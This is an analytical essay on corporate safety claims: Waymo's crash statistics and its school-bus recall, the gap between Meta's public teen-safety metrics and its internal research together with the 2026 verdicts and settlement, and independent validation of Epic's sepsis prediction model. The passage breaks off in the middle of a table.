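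A company could also fail this test with a safer car. A fleet with half the national death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 270 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. The national average is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and motorways. If deaths are rarer on city streets, Waymo needs even more miles.

Waymo can say much more about serious injuries. Its figures to March 2026 imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, when human drivers would have had about 50. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and even a cautious estimate puts the reduction above 80%. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, because many of the same crashes cause both. But that inference could be wrong if the software has a rare weakness that leads to unusually severe crashes.

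Changes to the software make the problem harder. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it replaced its software every three months at that pace, each version would have only enough miles to rule out a death rate more than five times the national average. A long record is therefore good evidence about past versions but weaker evidence about a new one that behaves differently, as Waymo discovered with school buses.

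### The school bus violations

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's taxis began driving past stopped buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about one incident in Atlanta.

Waymo later explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop sign extended. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, so millions of safe miles on earlier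 versions did not reveal it.

Waymo found the first known case itself, through routine monitoring, on 22 September. On 30 October it decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular update. These were good signs, since Uber had seldom examined the recordings it already had. But Waymo then reassured people too soon:

- In October it said it had improved its systems, according to School Bus Fleet.
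- On 5 November it wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Waymo began installing the correction that same day and did not finish until 17 November.
- In early December it announced a recall but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. It refused to suspend service around schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

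The school district replied to the November letter with a list of 19 violations it had recorded since the start of the school year, five of them after the letter. In one, a taxi drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology. Some of the cars in the five later violations may not have received the correction yet, but a parent who read that updates were "in place" would not have known that.

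Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

More violations followed, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. Its preliminary account, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows why correcting the software had not been enough. On 12 January a Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a human assistant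 in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

Waymo's correction may have fixed the fault the company had found, but the school district wanted to know whether the taxis would stop passing its buses. An assistant's mistake could still cause the same violation. AECL made a similar error with the Therac-25 when it treated a repair to the switches as protection against overdoses in general.

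On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. This is serious evidence against Waymo's assurance, but it does not show that the remedy had no effect. The fault had existed for only about two months before the remedy, so the period after it is probably much longer. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the remedy.

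The public cannot make that comparison. NHTSA has kept Waymo's incident count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That may be true, but schools close for the summer, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. As of November, NHTSA had not decided whether the remedy was adequate, and the NTSB had not published a probable cause for the violations.

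### What outsiders could check

Before the Tempe crash, the public had almost no way to check Uber's safeguards. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan and apply for permission, and NHTSA only invited them to submit voluntary self-assessments. Uber had the information about the braking delay and the videos of distracted operators, and the NTSB learned about them because someone had died. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the self-assessments, and that Arizona have experts review each application.

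Tesla gave the public a number without the data researchers would need to judge it: how many miles drivers had covered with Autopilot on each type of road, and how many crashes Tesla's system had missed. NHTSA could demand information from the company and test the recalled cars itself, but its investigation took more than two years. For most of that time, owners had little information except Tesla's misleading comparison.

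Waymo lets researchers download its mileage in each city, the benchmarks and a list linking its crashes to the reports that NHTSA publishes (Waymo, 2025). Researchers can challenge how a crash was classified or recalculate the results with a different benchmark. They still have to trust Waymo's mileage, and they cannot inspect its software. But anyone who thinks Waymo's headline claim is wrong can look for the mistake, which was not possible with Uber's or Tesla's claims.

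Waymo's public data cover crashes, so they leave out cases where a taxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The most useful independent evidence of these violations came from cameras that the Austin school district had mounted on its buses to catch drivers who failed to stop.

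## What Meta told the public about teenagers and what its own research found

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published safety figures with a gap like the one in Waymo's crash data. The figures measured how much rule-breaking content people saw, but not how many people had a harmful experience. In 2021 Meta's researchers asked Instagram users about harmful experiences, and young teenagers' answers were far more worrying than the published figures. In 2026 juries and judges considered whether the company had misled the public.

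### What Meta said in public

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a House committee in March 2021 that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health. In January 2024 he told senators that scientists had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Many independent researchers would have agreed with the second statement, but both were about science in general and left out what Meta's own studies had found.

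In 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Meta in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. Meta said it could not. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a summary of court documents by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls this answer a lie. The charge depends on what Meta could have learned about teenage girls in particular, so studies of its users in general do not settle it.

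Meta also announced safety tools, and by 2023 it counted more than 30 of them. One was Take a Break, which reminds people to close Instagram after a set time. When Meta launched it in December 2021, the company said more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That figure leaves out teenagers who never set one. If one teenager in 100 turns the reminders on and 90% of those keep them, fewer than 1% of teenagers are using the tool. At a trial in August 2026, lawyers for several states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting Take a Break although very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

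### How a tiny percentage can hide a common experience

Meta's enforcement reports, which it has published since 2018, looked more rigorous. Their main measure is prevalence, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of views for content that broke its rules. This is a sensible way to judge content moderation because it gives more weight to posts that more people see. In the third quarter of 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%, or five to six views in every 10,000.

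In an internal survey that year, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Both numbers can be correct, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people, each of whom views many things in a week.

Suppose a teenager views 300 posts, videos and comments a day, or 2,100 a week. If a fraction p of all views is of harmful content and those views occur at random, the teenager's chance of seeing harmful content at least once in a week is 1 − (1 − p)^2,100.

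| Harmful share of views | Equivalent to | Teenagers who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | 65% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 0.0067% | 1 in 15,000 | 13% |
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |

An experience that reaches 13% of teenagers every week could therefore account for only one view in 15,000. Meta's published range for bullying was 0.01 percentage points wide, so a problem of that size could appear or disappear without moving the figure outside that range. Prevalence is very weak evidence of how many teenagers are harmed.

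Prevalence also doesn't show whether everyone shares a risk or it falls on a few. At 0.05%, the average teenager in this example sees about one harmful item a week. If all of these items went to one teenager in ten, those teenagers would each see about ten a week and the rest none, but Meta would still report 0.05%.

Even this calculation favours the metric, because it assumes that reviewers would count any unwanted sexual advance in the sample. Advances often come in private messages, but Meta designed the metric for content that people view on the platform. A message can also frighten a 14-year-old without breaking any rule. Meta's bullying figure was similarly limited to cases that reviewers could recognise without hearing from the person targeted.

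The survey let teenagers decide for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance, and those with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. It also didn't compare Instagram with other apps or with school. But even if the true figure were half as high, about one young teenager in 15 would be receiving unwanted sexual advances in any given week. According to the Tech Oversight Project's summary, more than 8% of the same age group said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram in the past week.

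Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said in 2023 that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that the company acts on both. They do measure different things, but Meta regularly published prevalence figures and kept the survey results internal. Parents therefore had only the prevalence figures, which don't measure what a parent would want to know.

### The 2021 leaks and Arturo Béjar's warnings

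The public first saw Meta's research on teenagers in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. But the underlying survey result applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% of whom said Instagram made them feel worse.

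Meta replied that the reporting was selective. Its researchers had asked teenagers about 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. On all except body image, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Meta's point is fair, but an average benefit does not cancel harm to a large minority. The survey also recorded what girls believed caused their feelings, which is weak evidence of either help or harm.

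Arturo Béjar managed engineers working on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. In October 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about the survey on harmful experiences and proposed that Meta measure such experiences regularly. He says Zuckerberg never replied. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee about the email and the 13% figure. He argued that Meta should ask teenagers often about unwanted advances, publish the answers, and give teenagers an easy way to report an advance even if the message broke no rule.

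Béjar testified again at the August 2026 trial, this time as a witness for the states. He said Meta's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences much more often than the company acknowledged in public. He also said Meta put profit ahead of safety, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Béjar had worked on the problem and was testifying under oath, but the trial ended in a settlement before a jury could weigh his testimony. His account of the survey is stronger evidence than his account of executives' motives, because others can check the survey.

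### What plaintiffs found in Meta's files

Many more internal documents became public in November 2025, in a brief filed by school districts and others suing Meta and its competitors. Most of what follows is allegation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the extracts and no jury has ruled on the brief as a whole.

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before a 17th led to suspension. The plaintiffs call this the "17x" policy. The Tech Oversight Project describes it as a rule for accounts known to engage in trafficking, which goes further than Jayakumar's quoted words, because solicitation does not always involve trafficking. Meta says it now removes accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking. A threshold of 17 is still hard to reconcile with Meta's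 claim of "zero tolerance" for child sexual abuse material. Jayakumar also testified that Instagram had no simple way to report such material, and that she raised this several times after joining in 2020.

The plaintiffs also allege that Meta delayed making teenagers' accounts private, a setting that limits which strangers can see and contact them. According to the brief, Meta's growth team had calculated by 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made their accounts private by default. Instagram started making new accounts private by default for people under 16 in July 2021, and in September 2024 it extended the protection to existing accounts and to everyone under 18. The Tech Oversight Project therefore dates the rollout too late when it says Meta began only in 2024, seven years after identifying the dangers. The allegation of delay is stronger for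 the years between 2021 and 2024, when many teenagers still had public accounts. In 2022 an internal audit allegedly found that a feature suggesting accounts to follow had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the polling company Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment to find out what happened when people stopped using Meta's platforms for a week. Surveys cannot easily show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more, but an experiment can if the researchers decide who stops. According to the plaintiffs' brief, people who stopped reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

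Meta ended the work and did not publish the result. It said news stories about Facebook had influenced the participants, so those who already believed the platform was bad for them reported feeling better when they left. Stone later said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. The Tech Oversight Project says the company cited harmful media coverage, which makes it sound as if Meta's stated reason was fear of bad publicity.

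The objection has some force. Unlike people given a placebo in a drug trial, people who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, so their expectations may affect their answers. But Meta's researchers would have known that before they began. They could have asked participants beforehand what they thought of Facebook, then checked whether the effect was confined to those who disliked it. One employee insisted in an internal message that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another asked whether withholding bad results would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

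Independent researchers got similar results from larger experiments. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported on about 35,000 US Facebook and Instagram users, some of whom they paid to stay off one platform for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who stayed off Facebook and by 0.04 among those who stayed off Instagram. An effect of 0.04 would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, most of the Instagram effect came from women under 25. Meta took part in the research, so it did allow publication of an unflattering result. But the participants were adults, and they too knew which group they were in.

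Mercury's finding was therefore probably correct about the direction of the effect, though the published extracts do not show how large the effect was. Meta's reason for dismissing Mercury was plausible, as Merck's naproxen explanation had been, but Meta should have used it to design a better study.

### An outside test of the teen safety tools

In September 2025 Béjar, several child safety groups, and academics from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, published a test of Instagram's tools for teenagers. They set up accounts posing as teenagers and adults and tried to do what each tool was supposed to prevent. They were able to test 47 of the 53 tools on their list.

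They judged that 30 of the 47, or 64%, did not work or no longer existed. Nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as Meta described. The failures included search suggestions that led teenage accounts toward material on self-harm and eating disorders.

Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. It said teenagers placed in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Meta had also announced that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds kept the protections on, though teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them.

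The test is good evidence that particular tools failed, since anyone can repeat it, but weaker evidence about teenagers' overall safety. It gives each tool equal weight, although private accounts by default probably matter more than a dozen optional reminders, and a tool that Meta has replaced with a better one would count as a failure. Béjar and the groups he worked with were also long-standing critics of Meta. Meta's claim about outcomes is about the more important question, but answering that question requires comparing similar teenagers with and without the protections, ideally in randomly assigned groups. Meta can run such experiments more easily than almost any other organisation.

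### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

Five outcomes in 2026 are easy to confuse, because three came from New Mexico and several concerned the same features.

| Date | Who decided | Outcome | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury | Meta misrepresented the safety of its platforms and exposed young users to danger | $375 million | The judge added the August order in the same case |
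| 25 March | Los Angeles jury | Negligence by Meta and YouTube helped cause one woman's harm | $6 million, half of it punitive | New trial refused in June; both companies appealed in July |
| 6 August | New Mexico judge | Meta created a public nuisance | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| 26 August | No finding | Settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion | A federal judge approved it the same day |
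| 25 September | New Mexico jury | Meta wilfully made 26 false statements about privacy and other matters | $25 billion, set by a judge on 21 October | Meta said it would appeal |

In March the New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were and for exposing young people to sexual exploitation and mental health harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

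The judge then ruled in August on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to a whole community. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he found endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders among young people, and that the platforms contributed to child sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, of which $420 million is for treatment and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. Meta disagreed and said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

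The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that Meta's negligence and YouTube's negligence were each a substantial factor in her harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

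The August settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week. In June the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused to dismiss the states' claims because the two sides disagreed about the facts, including whether Meta had deceived anyone. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that individuals and schools can still sue. Texas reached its own agreement for more than $1 billion.

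The 47 states and their partners will receive at least $12.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Route Fifty's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the guaranteed amount at about $12.7 billion, apparently because it starts from a total of $18 billion that includes Texas. Meta pays the rest of the $17.1 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits for young users, including a one-hour daily limit. The full $17.1 billion, which would be paid over ten years, is less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

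Meta also accepted changes to its products. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which partly meets Béjar's proposal. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an injunction bars the company from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

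The September verdict grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and was mostly not about teenagers. In that scandal, a political consulting firm obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. The jury found 26 of 34 statements wilfully false. The statements concerned privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's investigation of app developers, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported. "Wilfully" means that the jurors rejected honest overconfidence as an explanation.

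After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports the judge's finding that the company notified users about two apps out of thousands. The judge also found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them.

### What a finding of misrepresentation proves about harm

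The September penalty was based on 43.9 million violations, a number that reflects New Mexico's population and how many statements were false, not the number of victims. The state argued that Facebook had deceived all of its roughly 2.1 million residents, including those who did not use it. The jury agreed and found 2.1 million violations on certain counts. About 21 such counts add up to the total. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been almost $219.5 billion, but the judge reduced it to about $570 per violation.

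Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Appeal courts may or may not accept this as a reason to reduce the penalty, but it is important for understanding what the jury decided. Whether a company describes its product truthfully is a separate question from whether the product is harmful. The main question about an assurance is whether the public can rely on it, and a verdict of misrepresentation means that it could not. The verdict does not establish how much depression Instagram causes.

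The Los Angeles verdict and the nuisance order did address harm. The jury decided that the platforms' negligence helped injure one woman, which is little evidence about the average teenager. The judge's finding covered young people across New Mexico, so it comes closest to a ruling on the disputed science. But civil courts generally decide only which side's account is more likely, and they must rule on the evidence they have even when researchers would prefer to wait. Meta is contesting both decisions.

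Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that existing studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had calculated in 2019, from surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, reviewed much the same research in 2023 and warned that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children. He cited a study in which adolescents who used it for more than three hours a day had double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because the average effect can be small while some teenagers suffer badly, and because studies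 that fail to prove harm do not establish that social media is safe.

Zuckerberg's statement to senators in 2024 was therefore defensible as a summary of the science on mental health, but that defense doesn't apply to the 13% figure. An unwanted sexual advance toward a 14-year-old is a harm in itself, whether or not it later shows up in a measure of depression, and Meta could count such advances without waiting for the scientific debate to be settled.

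### Selective quotation

Meta says the plaintiffs' brief relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Employees do joke, exaggerate and complain about colleagues' decisions in internal chats. One employee wrote that Meta needed to optimise for teenagers "sneaking a look" at their phones in chemistry class, and added a smiley. Readers cannot tell from that remark alone what the company decided.

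Meta and its critics have both quoted selectively from a 2018 survey in which Meta's researchers asked 20,000 American Facebook users about problems controlling their use. The Tech Oversight Project reports that 58% had some level of addiction. That figure alone would lead readers to overestimate the problem, because 55% of users had what the researchers classed as a mild level and 3.1% a severe one. When Meta's researchers published the study in 2019, they gave the 3.1% and, the plaintiffs allege, left out the 55%.

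This defence is more convincing for single remarks than for the survey on unwanted advances or the calculation that private accounts would lose Meta 1.5 million teenage users, because Meta had asked for those analyses. The company could answer selective quotation by publishing the full studies. In 2021 it released two of the leaked slide decks, with its own annotations.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

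Meta's internal research became the main evidence against it. A competitor that had never asked teenagers about sexual advances would have had no survey to leak, and could truthfully have told Congress that it didn't know how many teenagers received them. Executives at other companies may conclude that they are safer not asking. That would be bad for the public, since outsiders cannot easily survey a platform's users or run experiments on its features.

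Some evidence suggests that this has happened at Meta. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that after the 2021 leaks the company's lawyers had begun screening and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the claim and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. The number of approved studies does not show which questions, if any, the lawyers removed. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers, while approving the settlement, raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential.

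Whether lawsuits deter companies from researching harms depends on what courts punish. If a company is liable whenever its research reveals a harm, its safest course is not to do the research. The New Mexico cases were largely about the gap between what Meta knew and what it said, and a company can close that gap by speaking more carefully or publishing its results. Negligence law also gives companies some reason to investigate, because a court can fault them for failing to discover a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. But that failure is harder to prove than a contradiction between an email and a press release, so a company that knows little still has an advantage.

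A more direct remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether to investigate. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will examine how Meta introduces the new safety features and how well they work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general, the public gets summaries, and most of Meta's obligations last ten years. If the auditor surveys teenagers about unwanted advances, parents could get regular updates of the figure that Béjar sent to Zuckerberg in 2021. However, the auditor can see only material that is not legally privileged, so research that Meta conducts under its lawyers' direction may be unavailable to the auditor.

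## Epic's sepsis alarm and a developer's accuracy figures tested in a hospital

A hospital can check a software company's claims against its own patients' records, whereas outsiders need Meta's cooperation to learn how often teenagers receive unwanted advances. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran such a check on Epic Systems' alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that stops organs working properly. Epic had given hospitals figures that suggested the alarm was fairly accurate, but in 2021 the researchers reported that it had missed two-thirds of their hospital's sepsis cases. Epic has since rebuilt the alarm, and its figures for the new version have proved much more accurate.

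### How the alarm reached hundreds of hospitals

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but the first symptoms are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says it is hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care.

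An early-warning model is meant to identify these patients using data the hospital already collects. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the software calculated a score from 0 to 100 using information in a patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Staff received an alert if the score reached the threshold the hospital had chosen.

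Epic already supplied record-keeping software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Many of them could therefore add the alarm easily. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it. Epic had developed and tested the model behind the alarm on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but most of the evidence was in documents for its customers.

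Three measures describe how well such a model works:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

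Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The Michigan test

External validation means testing a product's claimed performance on new data, independently of the people who built it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent validation of Epic's alarm. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if the patient met federal surveillance criteria, or had a relevant diagnostic code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

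By this definition, 2,552 stays (6.6%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would still have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

An alert gives a nurse some reason to check a patient, but there is almost no reason to worry less about a patient who isn't flagged. In 1,000 hospital stays like those in Michigan, about 66 patients have sepsis and 934 do not. The model flags 33% of the patients with sepsis, or 22, and 17% of the others, or 159. Of the 181 flagged patients, 22 have sepsis, so an alert raises the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to about 12%. Without an alert, the probability is 44 out of 819, or 5.4%. An alert therefore multiplies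 the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.8.

Before the results came out, nurses at the same hospital had complained about the number of alerts. The hospital paused the alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. This is weaker evidence against the model, because a large number of very sick patients could trigger many alerts even if every alert were accurate.

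### Why Epic's figures were higher

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect built a model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. But an alarm is most useful when clinicians have not yet recognised that a patient has sepsis.

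Singh also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams had defined sepsis differently. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for its own definition, but a hospital that read them as a measure of early warning would have been badly misled.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and that order can raise the patient's score. The model then appears to have predicted sepsis when its score only reflects the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage.

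Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such clues. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-off times:

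| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the scores that could have given doctors new information. With all scores included, it did even better than Epic had claimed, but software that simply repeated doctors' suspicions could also do well on that test, so a hospital that wants to find overlooked patients can learn little from it.

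Some of the fall occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders when suspicion first appeared, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. This model's AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of the decline, and leakage much of the remainder. The study covered only one hospital, and an order for a lactate test is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

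The model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of only 14.7% within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Texas.

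The sepsis model also performed poorly beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65. The gap between Epic's figure and outside results was much smaller for its model of unplanned readmissions. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73 at one site, and five outside studies gave a pooled AUC of 0.70. Epic's accuracy figures were therefore not uniformly inflated, but a customer could not have known in advance which ones would hold at other hospitals.

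### Epic's reply

Epic replied in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on ordinary wards should use a higher one.

This is a fair point about false alarms, but the threshold was not hypothetical. The hospital's operations committee had chosen it, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain why Epic's AUC was so much higher, because the AUC summarises performance across all thresholds.

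Epic also said that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, the model would probably have identified 183 patients in Michigan in real use who might otherwise have been missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues had reported the same 183 patients, who had sepsis but did not get antibiotics in time, as evidence of how little the model added. They were 7% of sepsis cases, and because the model flagged 6,971 stays, staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of them. Some hospitals might accept that workload for a deadly condition, but they would need to know the number before deciding. The later result from Kamran and colleagues is more damaging because they tested the model on almost exactly the task Epic said it was meant for.

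Epic denied being secretive and said customers could see the full formula, the inputs and accuracy measurements. That let hospitals check the figures, but independent researchers and patients did not have the same access. No published evidence suggests that Epic disbelieved its own figures, so its assurances look more like overconfidence than deception.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. To identify sepsis in the training data, Epic used the Sepsis-3 definition rather than billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a clinical definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function.

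Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86. They measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, so this time the developer's figures were about right. The old model, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

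To compare the four systems, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
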